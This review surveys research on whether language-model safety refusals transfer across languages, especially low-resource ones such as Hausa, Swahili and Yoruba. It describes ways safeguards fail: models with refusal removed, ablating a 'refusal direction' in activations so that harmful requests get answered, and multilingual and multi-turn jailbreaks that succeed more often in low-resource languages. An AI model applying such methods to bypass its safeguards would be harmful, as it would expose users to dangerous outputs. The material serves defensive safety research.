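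Adding the chat vector last worked best. The version in the bottom row answered entirely in Chinese, so English replies cannot explain its low rate. This also limits the explanation for Li and Lee's result, because safety behavior from Meta's chat training can clearly carry over into Chinese replies. The practical lesson for developers is to add the language before the safety training, at least when they have the base model, but many companies release only the chat version.

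In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) continued to pretrain Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chat models on up to 250,000 documents in each of seven languages, including Amharic, Bengali and Burmese. The adapted models scored better than the originals on some tests, including ToxiGen and a second hate-speech test in those languages.

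These tests compared the probabilities each model assigned to harmless and hateful sentences, not the text it generated, and a model can improve on them simply by learning the language. Results also varied by test. Plain adaptation of Llama, for example, lowered its scores on a truthfulness test by more than ten points. More text was not the only change, because the researchers also added 10,000 new tokens to the models' vocabulary for each language. Their result is compatible with Li and Lee's, because a model may become both better at distinguishing hateful sentences from harmless ones and more likely to produce hateful ones.

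Neither test measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. Erosion of refusal is therefore plausible but unproven, and any loss could range from trivial to serious.

### Protecting the safety training

If refusal does fade, developers have ways to limit the loss. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety as an old task that a model must remember while learning a new one. In their most successful method, dark experience replay, the developer saves some harmful requests together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Later training then minimizes two quantities at once:

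total loss = error on the new data + λ × squared difference between the current scores and the saved ones

The number λ sets how much weight the old behavior gets. Across three model families, the method kept unsafe response rates lower than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the new tasks were arithmetic, sentiment classification and programming. Learning a language takes far more text and is meant to change how the model represents words, so the method may not work as well for that.

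Merging models is the other approach, and Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, applied it to two languages with little text, Chichewa and Māori. They started from Google's Gemma 3 base models and continued pretraining on about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. A third of each mix was real text in the language, a third was text translated from English, and a third was English. After instruction training, they combined the resulting language expert with Google's chat model:

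merged model = base + α × (chat − base) + β × (expert − base)

Each name stands for all of a model's weights. For Chichewa, α was 0.4 and β was 0.6, the values that gave the best average over Chichewa and English. The merged model with 4 billion weights therefore received only 40% of the changes from Google's chat training, but it recovered most of the safety scores.

| Chichewa models, tested in English | Gemma 3 chat | Expert before merging | Merged |
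|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, 4 billion weights (higher is safer) | 81.5 | 42.5 | 77.6 |
| ToxiGen, 12 billion weights (higher is safer) | 86.2 | 60.6 | 86.5 |
| Toxic continuations, 4 billion weights (lower is safer) | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 |
| Toxic continuations, 12 billion weights (lower is safer) | 0.21 | 4.26 | 0.85 |

As with AfriqueQwen, the low scores of the unmerged experts are not evidence of forgetting, because the experts came from the base model and never had Google's safety training. Merging added the effects of that training for the first time.

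All of these tests were in English, so they show that a Chichewa model can remain safe in English, but not whether the merged model refuses harmful requests in Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues warn that merging is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages.

### An experiment that would isolate the text

None of these studies varied the amount of pretraining text in one language while keeping everything else the same. That would require several models with the same architecture and tokenizer that differ only in how much text in that language they were pretrained on.

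Swahili would be a good choice, because Yu and colleagues found 2.9 billion tokens of it before applying their cap. One copy could get no Swahili and the others 3 million, 30 million, 300 million and nearly 3 billion tokens. Tenfold steps make sense because the differences between languages suggest that each tenfold increase matters about equally. The researchers would draw the smaller samples at random from the largest one to keep the topics and quality the same. English text, rather than repeated Swahili, would make up the difference in length. In a run of 100 billion tokens, this would change the amount of English by at most about 3%.

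All copies would then need the same basic instruction training, without any refusals, because, as *The Language Barrier* shows, a raw base model gives so few relevant replies that its unsafe response rate is a poor measure of safety. The researchers would then test each copy, fine-tune all of them on the same English refusals, and test again. The two tests would give the transfer ratio at each amount of Swahili and the final refusal rate, which matters more to users.

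The tests would need both harmful and harmless requests, and native speakers to distinguish refusals from replies that show the model didn't understand. Ideally, native speakers would also write the requests, as they did for *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), which contains 5,717 Kazakh requests in the style of children and teenagers. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of them, with rates from 5.5% to 53.8% depending on the category. These figures come from a single test of a finished model, but running such a set before and after safety fine-tuning would measure transfer.

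When about 40% of replies are unsafe, reliably detecting a 5-point difference in that rate between two models takes roughly 1,500 replies from each. Detecting a 2.4-point difference, as in the ALMA comparison, takes about 6,500 from each. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much models trained the same way differ by chance.

The experiment should also include a language unrelated to Swahili, such as Finnish, whose text stays the same throughout. If refusal improves equally in both languages, as it did in the two groups in the ALMA comparison, the Swahili text is probably not the cause. If refusal improves only in Swahili, and the models still rarely refuse harmless requests, there is a strong case for collecting more text. If the models understand more Swahili but refuse no more often, the text has improved only their Swahili. Harmful answers might also peak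 at an intermediate amount of Swahili text, which would be much better evidence for a U-shape than any comparison between languages.

The researchers could also fine-tune another set of copies on a few thousand Swahili refusals in addition to the English ones. Developers could then see whether another 300 million tokens of Swahili text or a small set of refusal examples improves safety more. To measure how much the added text erodes refusal behavior, the researchers could train one copy on the Swahili text before safety fine-tuning and another on the same text afterwards.

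Continued pretraining of an existing model would approximate pretraining this many models from scratch, with less compute. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in about 18 hours on 16 GPUs. But an existing model has usually seen some Swahili already, so there would be no baseline trained on no Swahili at all.

A rougher version of this experiment requires no new pretraining. A researcher could give the models that Yu and colleagues released, and the base models they started from, the same English safety fine-tuning. The released models were trained on about a billion additional tokens each of Hausa and Swahili, 368 million of Tswana, and none of Twi. If adding text in a language helps refusal transfer to it, these models should refuse harmful requests more often than the base models in Hausa and Swahili, with a smaller difference in Tswana and almost none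 in Twi.

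## How far safety fine-tuning in some languages reaches others

Models may refuse less in Hausa than in French because developers gave them fewer Hausa examples of refusal. Researchers can test this by safety-training a model in some languages and measuring the change in others. If the model becomes safer only in the languages used in that training, the safety data matters most. If it becomes safer in every language, a lack of Hausa safety examples can't be the main reason for weak refusal in Hausa.

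### English examples that reduced toxicity in 17 languages

A striking case of transfer comes from a task close to refusal. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models to continue text without becoming toxic, using DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same opening. They then tested the models in 17 languages, with about 1,000 openings per language chosen to draw out toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations of each opening. Perspective API, an automated scorer, rated the continuations for toxicity. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

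| Model | Weights | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The Llama 2 result is the most relevant to pretraining, because that model's pretraining data was mostly English and it still became much less toxic in the other languages. The larger models probably improved less because the researchers trained only small add-on modules, which held under 2% of the weights.

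Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 neurons. A neuron becomes active in response to certain patterns in the text and then makes certain next tokens more likely. These 36 neurons promoted toxic words with similar meanings in several languages, and toxic openings in many languages activated them. The English training made these neurons less active, so toxicity fell in the other languages too. When the researchers reduced the same neurons' activity directly, without any training, the average toxicity score over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

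### Predicting where transfer will be weak

Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. To see whether this was predictable, Li and colleagues used a test called bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic openings in both English and another language, such as Hindi, and recorded mGPT's internal representation of each one as a list of numbers. They then matched each Hindi sentence to the English sentence with the most similar representation, and counted a success if the two were translations of each other. The success rate is high when the model represents the same meaning similarly in both languages.

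Retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages (0.73² = 0.53). The four languages with the weakest transfer were also the four with the fewest tokens in mGPT's training data, which suggests that pretraining plays a role.

However, Hindi, Korean and Arabic also use other scripts and differ from English in many ways, and transfer was strongest to Germanic and Romance languages, which resemble English. Czech is the most informative of the four because it uses the Latin alphabet and belongs to the same broad language family as English, yet English training helped it little. This suggests that the amount of text matters, but one language is weak evidence. The study also didn't cover languages such as Yoruba or Khmer, because Perspective API supports only high- and mid-resource languages.

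### Why refusal may not transfer as easily

Continuing text without toxicity is a simpler task than refusing a harmful request. To avoid toxicity, the model only has to make some words less likely, and the same few neurons promote those words in many languages. To refuse, it has to interpret the request, detect the harm and decline. A request for help with insurance fraud may contain no toxic words, and a polite, well-written answer to it is still harmful.

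The scoring is also more forgiving because a nonsensical continuation counts as a success if it isn't toxic, and mGPT's continuations did become somewhat less fluent after the training. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, which found that refusal transferred poorly from English. Their experiment shows how far transfer can go when a behavior depends on parts of the model that its languages share, but a separate test is needed to find out whether refusal depends on such parts.

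### Refusal training in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran such a test on the Llama models with refusal removed, comparing four training sets drawn from RefusEU, their dataset of refusals. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. The low-resource label fits Polish poorly, so the table calls the groups Western and Eastern. It gives unsafe response rates for the models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and how often the smaller model replied in the user's language.

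| Training examples | 8B, Western | 8B, Eastern | 8B, Eastern: replies in the user's language | 70B, Western | 70B, Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 84% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only (2,889) | 1.8% | 3.3% | 49% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six Western languages (17,334) | 2.6% | 3.8% | 69% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English (31,779) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 64% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages (34,668) | 1.1% | 6.0% | 70% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

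Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone is not enough. This holds for the larger model, although English training alone removed 87% of the unsafe responses in the Eastern languages, compared with 99% for training in all 12 languages. The difference was largest in Slovenian, where the unsafe response rate was 19.8% after English training and 1.5% after training in all 12.

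Some of that difference may come from the number of examples, because the 12-language set is 12 times as large as the English one. Splitting 2,889 examples evenly among the 12 languages would have made the comparison fairer.

The smaller model's results contradict this conclusion, since English-only training made it safer in the Eastern languages than training in all 12 languages did. This is probably because it mostly stopped replying in those languages. It answered 74% of Slovak requests in Slovak before English-only training and 23% after. The larger model nearly always replied in the user's language, so its results are better evidence of whether refusal itself transferred.

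A refusal in the wrong language is still safe, but the training also worsened answers to harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models simple tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had an AI model score the answers for correctness from 1 to 5. In the Eastern languages, the smaller model's average fell from 2.1 to 1.1 after English-only training and to 1.7 after training in all 12 languages. English-only training made this model safer in Slovak and Latvian partly because it left the model almost unable to do simple tasks in those languages.

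Safety fine-tuning also transferred to English. Training on the other 11 languages cut the unsafe response rate in English from 74.7% to 2.5% in the smaller model and from 81.1% to 2.4% in the larger one.

### Does it help if the languages are related?

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. For each training language, the table shows the average unsafe response rate across the other 11.

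| Training language | Average in the other 11 | Training language | Average in the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.7% | Italian | 11.4% |
| French | 3.7% | Slovenian | 11.6% |
| German | 6.2% | Slovak | 11.7% |
| Polish | 8.6% | Portuguese | 12.1% |
| Czech | 8.9% | Lithuanian | 16.0% |
| Spanish | 8.9% | Latvian | 22.0% |

The order roughly follows how much text each language has on the web. Transfer may therefore depend on the amount of pretraining text in the language of the safety examples, as well as in the language they are meant to reach. For example, training on Latvian refusals may transfer less to other languages if the model was pretrained on little Latvian text.

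The quality of the examples doesn't seem to explain the ranking of training languages. When a researcher checked 100 items per language, only 63% of the supposedly harmful answers were actually dangerous in French, the same as in Latvian. Yet French was the second-best training language and Latvian the worst.

The paper reports that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. Some of the figures support this. After Spanish training, 1.9% of Portuguese responses were unsafe, compared with an average of 9.6% in the ten other languages. But 12.4% of Spanish responses were unsafe after Italian training, compared with 4.7% after Polish training. English training also worked better than training in a close relative in every obvious case, including Latvian (6.2% unsafe, against 13.8% after Lithuanian training) and Slovak (3.6%, against 6.1%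 after Czech training).

These comparisons are also distorted when the model replies in a different language from the request. After French training, the model gave harmful answers to only 1.9% of Slovak requests, but it wrote just 8% of its replies in Slovak. After Italian training, the figures were 25.3% and 79%. French may look like a good training language for Slovak partly because the model mostly stopped replying in Slovak after French training. Repeating the single-language runs on the larger model, which rarely switches languages, would show whether relatedness between languages helps.

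### Languages left out of the safety training

Neuwinger and colleagues tested transfer more broadly. They trained models on safety examples in English and 43 other languages, then tested them in 16 more languages absent from those examples. The table gives average unsafe response rates before and after supervised training and DPO.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
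| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The untrained languages ended at most 1.2 percentage points worse than the trained ones. For Llama, the difference was 0.1 points.

Many of the untrained languages have a close relative in the training set, such as Croatian for Bosnian and Portuguese for Galician. But Basque, which has no known relatives, also improved, from 29.2% to 1.5% in Llama. Georgian, which has its own script, fell from 21.3% to 2.2%, and Maltese, which makes up 0.004% of the web crawl, fell from 8.4% to 1.5%. A language can evidently benefit from broad safety training without safety examples of its own or a large share of the web.

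Hausa benefited less, with Apertus's unsafe response rate falling only from 11.1% to 6.9%, the highest of any untrained language listed for that model. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. Perhaps the released model rarely gave usable answers in Amharic and the training taught it to, but this is a guess because the published figures don't separate garbled replies from refusals.

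Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the RefusEU refusals. On the MultiJail requests, it gave almost no harmful answers in nine languages other than English, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, even though RefusEU covers only one of them, Italian. The original Llama averaged 3.3% harmful answers. This suggests nearly perfect transfer from European languages to the others, but a model that refuses almost everything would get the same score, and the researchers didn't report how often this version refuses harmless requests.

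### The parts of a model that languages share

If safety training spreads because languages share parts of the model, disabling those parts should weaken refusal in many languages at once. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Bridges Safety?* on models with 8 to 9 billion weights. For each of ten languages, they looked for neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They linked two neurons in neighboring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changed the other. They call the resulting chains safety pathways. Shared pathways are those a language has in common with English.

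To test whether these pathways affect refusal, the researchers replaced the activity of the shared neurons with its average level on harmless requests. On a translated version of AdvBench, Llama's unsafe response rate in languages other than English rose from 31.4% to 52.7%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways barely changed these rates. The shared neurons therefore contribute to refusal in the other languages, which the toxicity experiment could not show.

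Miao and colleagues then trained only the weights in the English safety pathways, under 1% of the model, once with English examples alone and once with translations into other languages added. The table gives average unsafe response rates for Gemma-2-9B in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

| Training examples | AdvBench, translated | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 3.8% | 12.3% |
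| English only | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| English and other languages | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Safety fine-tuning on English examples alone produced 73% of the full improvement on AdvBench and 84% on MultiJail. Adding other languages made a bigger difference in Qwen3-8B, where it lowered the MultiJail rate from 23.4% with English alone to 8.3%.

In another experiment on Gemma, the researchers left one language at a time out of the training and tested the model in that language. The MultiJail rate, averaged over five such languages, fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Korean fell from 10.2% to 1.9% and Nepali from 13.7% to 2.9%, but Bengali fell only from 13.0% to 7.3%.

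Miao and colleagues link these results to pretraining. On the shared pathways, the difference between harmful and harmless requests looked more like the English difference in languages with more pretraining coverage. They suggest that a language with little coverage, such as Nepali, may therefore depend more on safety examples of its own. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't support it, since Nepali improved more than Bengali or Hungarian without any Nepali examples.

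The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's tables give different baselines. Gemma's starting rate in Bengali on MultiJail is 20.3% in one table and 13.0% in another, and the Qwen baselines also differ.

### Making the languages more alike

Developers can also try to strengthen the connection between languages during safety training. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a multilingual consistency loss to ordinary safety training in one language. This loss trains the model to represent the same content in different languages as vectors that lie along the same line. The aim is to avoid collecting many good refusals in every language. The paper reports better safety across languages for several models and training methods, with limited effect on the models' general usefulness.

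Li and colleagues' retrieval test suggests that transfer depends on how similarly a model represents two languages. Pretraining on more text is one way to make the representations similar. If developers can also do this by adjusting the representations during safety training, collecting billions of extra words is less urgent. The adjustment presumably works only if the model already understands the language to some extent, so it may help least where text is scarcest.

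*MPO* (2025) measures how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in English, and trains it to show an equally strong preference in other languages. Tests of this method have given conflicting results. Miao and colleagues found that it cut Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe response rate on MultiJail from 34.9% to 6.2%. Neuwinger and colleagues saw no benefit, measuring 3.3% for the original Llama and 3.9% for a public version trained with the method.

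Even in English, the two teams measured 14.6% and 1.6% for the same model on the same requests, so the different sets of languages they tested can't explain the tenfold difference in the starting rate. The main reason may be that they used different AI graders. Comparisons within each study are still informative, but rates from one study aren't comparable with rates from the other.

### How safety data is spread across languages

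Languages with little pretraining text usually get little safety data too, but an audit by Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, suggests that the two are less closely related than one might expect. They examined 20 datasets, not all publicly available, in Hausa, Swahili and French, which they treat as low-, mid- and high-resource languages. They assessed each dataset separately for each language it covers, because a dataset that is excellent in French may offer only machine translations in Hausa. The table shows how serious they judged six kinds of gap to be.

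| Kind of gap | Hausa | Swahili | French | Worse with fewer resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated or synthetic text instead of native text | Severe | Moderate | Mild | Yes |
| Data that is unreleased, restricted or unlicensed | Severe | Moderate | Mild | Yes |
| Missing types of harm | Severe | Moderate | Mild | Only partly |
| Poor translation quality within one project | Below the project's standard | Above it | Not measured | Yes, but for two languages only |
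| Low or unreported agreement between annotators | Mixed | Severe | Moderate | No |
| The same text reused in several datasets | Mild | Severe | Mild | No |

Only the first two gaps follow resource level cleanly. The ratings for missing types of harm don't show that Swahili and French are tied, each with native data on four of the six types the audit tracks. Hausa has native data on two. Swahili has native data on misinformation, from a project on a Kenyan election, while French has none. The audit found no Hausa data of any kind on self-harm.

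Onuoha and colleagues argue that what gets built for a language depends on what the researchers working on it care about and can manage, and only partly on how much text it has. A comparison of Hausa and Swahili supports this. Both are low-resource by crawl share, but their safety data differs a great deal.

The audit is small, with three languages and one person rating each dataset. Many of the datasets were made for detecting hate speech rather than teaching refusal. Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows which of these datasets they used.

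Onuoha and colleagues also suggest that scarce data explains why multi-turn attacks in African languages still work while single requests mostly fail, although they acknowledge that the cause could run the other way. Marx and Dunaiski's results count against this explanation, because multi-turn attacks succeeded even more often in English, which has the most safety data.

### Separating text from safety data

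The experiments rule out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that a model refuses only in the languages of its safety examples. Responses in Basque, Georgian and Maltese became safer without safety examples in those languages, and English examples alone removed most of the unsafe responses in 11 other European languages. Adding examples in a language improves its safety further, by a tenth of a percentage point in Llama and by more than 18 points for Slovenian in the larger RefusEU model. The size of this gain seems to depend on how many other languages the training already covers.

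*The Language Barrier* suggests that safety data doesn't fully explain how well safety training transfers. Its experiment with Llama 2 used the same number of safety examples for every language, but a gap still opened between high- and low-resource languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found small gaps in newer models, including Apertus, which was trained on text in 1,811 languages. Richer multilingual pretraining may allow safety training to spread so well in these models. But the newer study also used far more safety examples and different training methods, so comparing the two studies can't show whether pretraining made the difference.

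Safety data has stronger evidence of affecting transfer than pretraining text does. Researchers have changed the safety data many times while keeping a model's pretraining fixed, so the effect of safety data is well established. The case for pretraining text still rests on correlations, such as those with retrieval accuracy and with the order of the training languages in RefusEU. More pretraining text could well make transfer possible, but none of these experiments tested this by changing the text.

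A test that needs fewer resources could use the uneven coverage that the audit found. Within one language, the total amount of pretraining text is the same for every type of harm, but the safety data differs. If refusal depends mainly on safety data, a model trained on public datasets should do relatively well in Swahili on misinformation, where native data exists, and relatively badly on self-harm, where it doesn't. If its results relative to English are similar for both, gaps in Swahili safety data are probably not the main problem. Researchers would still have to check that the pretraining text covers both topics, since it may include much more Swahili about elections than about self-harm.

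## What the model recognizes as harmful, and when it acts on it

The same pattern of internal activity in a model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones across languages. Researchers can measure this pattern in several languages to check whether a model that answers a harmful request in Swahili failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and answered anyway.

### How to score a request

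A language model processes text in a few dozen stages called layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. The activations at the last token of a request are especially informative because the model uses them to begin its reply, and they have to reflect the whole request.

To find the harmfulness direction, researchers run a model on many harmful and many harmless requests and average each group's activations at one layer. They then subtract:

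difference = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

harmfulness direction = difference ÷ length of the difference

The direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Researchers score a new request by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results, a calculation called a projection.

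Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (6, 8) on harmful English requests and (0, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (6, 8), and dividing it by its length, 10 (the square root of 6² + 8²), gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10, and the average harmless one scores 0. A request at (−4, 3) also scores 0, even though it is some distance from the harmless average, because it differs in a way that is unrelated to harm.

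The difference between the two averages has a direction, which describes how they differ, and a length, which describes how far apart they are. Most studies of refusal take this method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). It also found that adding the difference to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it largely stops the model from refusing harmful ones. The direction therefore helps produce refusals, as well as being a way to measure harm.

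### A direction that languages share

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the English refusal direction also works in other languages. They translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages to create PolyRefuse, and computed the direction from harmful requests that the models tended to refuse. Removing the English direction weakened refusal in every language, and adding it strengthened refusal. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effects. The directions were also roughly parallel across languages, so the models seem to use one refusal mechanism across languages.

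Models refuse much less in some languages, which is odd if the mechanism is shared across languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means two tight groups far apart, and 0 means the groups overlap.

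| Model | Separation: English | Separation: German | Separation: Yoruba | Harmful requests not refused: German | Harmful requests not refused: Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 56.6% |

Separation is best in English in all three models, as this explanation predicts. But Llama and Qwen separate harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet refuse far less often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group but are poorly separated from the harmless ones. A compact group can get a fair silhouette score even if it has moved only a short way from the harmless requests, so the distance it has moved may matter more for refusal than how cleanly the groups separate.

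Yoruba, the only language in the study with very little text, was also the hardest to influence. With the English direction added, Gemma refused every harmful request in most languages but still failed to refuse 28% of those in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to languages in which a model already refuses reliably, and warn that it may not hold for languages with extremely little training data.

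### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova extended the test to three more languages with little text, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives each language's class on the scale of Joshi and colleagues, where class 5 languages have the most resources.

| Language | Resource class | Harmful requests not refused | Separation (silhouette) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
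| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Ivanova calls the third column "compliance", but it counts every reply that is not a refusal, including useless ones. In Belarusian, only about 16% of the replies were harmful.

The model refuses less often in languages with a lower resource class, which fits the idea that the amount of training text matters. Among the three languages Ivanova added, it also refuses less often in those less close to Russian. Belarusian shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language with many Russian loanwords, and Tajik is a variety of Persian written in Cyrillic. The model may refuse in Belarusian largely because it was trained on so much Russian. Closeness to Russian does not explain the results for Yoruba, which is unrelated to Russian but drew more refusals than Bashkir or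 Tajik. Five languages are too few to choose between the two explanations, and no native speakers of the three new languages checked the translations. Bad translations could easily have lowered refusal in Bashkir, where the check was weakest.

The English and Belarusian directions affected refusal in most of the languages tested. Removing the Bashkir direction changed almost nothing in English, but removing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful Belarusian requests that the model failed to refuse from 24.7% to 71.9%. Tajik and Belarusian evidently share some of the refusal mechanism, so Ivanova's conclusion that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affected refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik. Little can be learned from the results in Bashkir and Tajik themselves, because the model rarely refused harmful requests in those languages even before a direction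 was removed.

Comparing directions at only one layer may also hide some of the overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where its cosine with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01. The resemblance to English was strongest at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik.

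Adding the English direction cut the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So with a stronger signal, the model could refuse about half of the requests it normally answers in Bashkir and Tajik.

### Is the signal missing or too weak?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models recognize harm in low-resource languages at all.

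Aziz and colleagues scored harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages with a single direction derived from the ten languages in their high-resource tier. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. These results include several languages in which the models refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower on average in the low-resource languages, and the researchers had to add more of the direction in those languages to get the most refusals.

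Oppong and colleagues reached a much bleaker conclusion in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless requests survives in another language:

retained signal = (average harmful score − average harmless score in the target language) ÷ (average harmful score − average harmless score in English)

Both gaps are measured along the English direction. The table gives the retained signal for requests translated literally from English.

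| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

The retained signal exceeds 10% only for Swahili in Llama, where it is about 27%. This is the cosine between the Swahili and English differences, 0.46, multiplied by their relative length, with the Swahili difference 59% as long as the English one. Native speakers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. When they rewrote the requests to suit local culture, the signal was almost the same, at 27.7%, so unnatural translation does not seem to be the main problem.

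Llama may have been trained on more Swahili than Mistral and Qwen were. A property of Swahili alone cannot explain the exception, since Swahili had a negative signal in both of those models.

The two studies can still both be right about most languages, because AUC and retained signal measure different things. Suppose the earlier model with two activations refuses any request that scores at least 5. Harmful requests average 10 in English and 1.5 in another language, while harmless ones average 0 in both. In the other language, the harmful and harmless groups each have a standard deviation of 0.5.

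Harmful requests in that language score 1.5 higher than harmless ones on average. For a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, so the average gap is 2.1 standard deviations above zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUC is 0.98, even though the retained signal is 1.5 ÷ 10 = 15%. Yet the model refuses almost nothing, because a harmful request would have to score seven standard deviations above the average for harmful requests to reach 5.

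With a retained signal of 10%, the AUC would still be 0.92. The AUC alone would suggest that the model recognizes harm almost perfectly in this language, while the retained signal alone would suggest that most of the safety mechanism has been lost.

The example depends on the scores being tightly grouped. If their standard deviation were 2 instead of 0.5, the AUC would drop to 0.70. Wang and colleagues found a compact group in Yoruba, which suggests that tight grouping occurs. Aziz and colleagues measured lower scores, which show that harmful requests shift toward the harmless range. A signal too weak to reach a fixed threshold could therefore plausibly explain much of the refusal gap.

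### What the two studies still disagree about

A weak signal cannot explain the negative values. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic. In three of these four combinations, Oppong and colleagues found that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. If the scores were bell-shaped, that would put the AUC below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found it well above 0.5 in every case.

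The table compares their methods with those of *Minionese*, which also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and included Swahili and Yoruba.

| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues | *Minionese* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen | 16 in both | All |
| Source of the direction or classifier | Ten high-resource languages together | English | Each language separately, for the AUC |
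| Harmless requests | The same set, translated into every language | A different dataset for most languages | A harmless twin of each harmful request |

The difference in layer is unlikely to explain the disagreement in Qwen, where the measurements were only one layer apart, but it could matter more in Llama. The difference in direction might explain part of the disagreement, because in Qwen the pooled direction influenced refusal more than the English one did. In Llama, though, the two directions had similar effects.

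The harmless requests are the most likely cause. Oppong and colleagues drew them from one dataset for English, another for Amharic, a third for Hausa and Swahili, and a collection of English–Twi translations for Twi, so their average score could differ between languages because of their topic or form. If the harmless requests in the worked example came from a different dataset and averaged 2 instead of 0, the retained signal would be (1.5 − 2) ÷ 10 = −5%, even though the model responded to harmful requests exactly as before.

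This could also explain why Twi has a higher retained signal than Amharic or Hausa in every model, even though it probably has the least training text of the four languages. If the amount of text determined the signal, Twi should have the lowest.

Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand harmful requests but do not connect them to refusal, though the evidence for understanding is thin. They cite a Swahili reply in which Mistral offers to help sell stolen goods, but they also note that the model had only limited understanding of the request. Their measure of refusal behavior does not closely follow the retained signal. The models' average probability of producing a standard refusal phrase was 3.6% in Hausa and 0.2% in Swahili, even though Hausa had almost no retained signal in any model.

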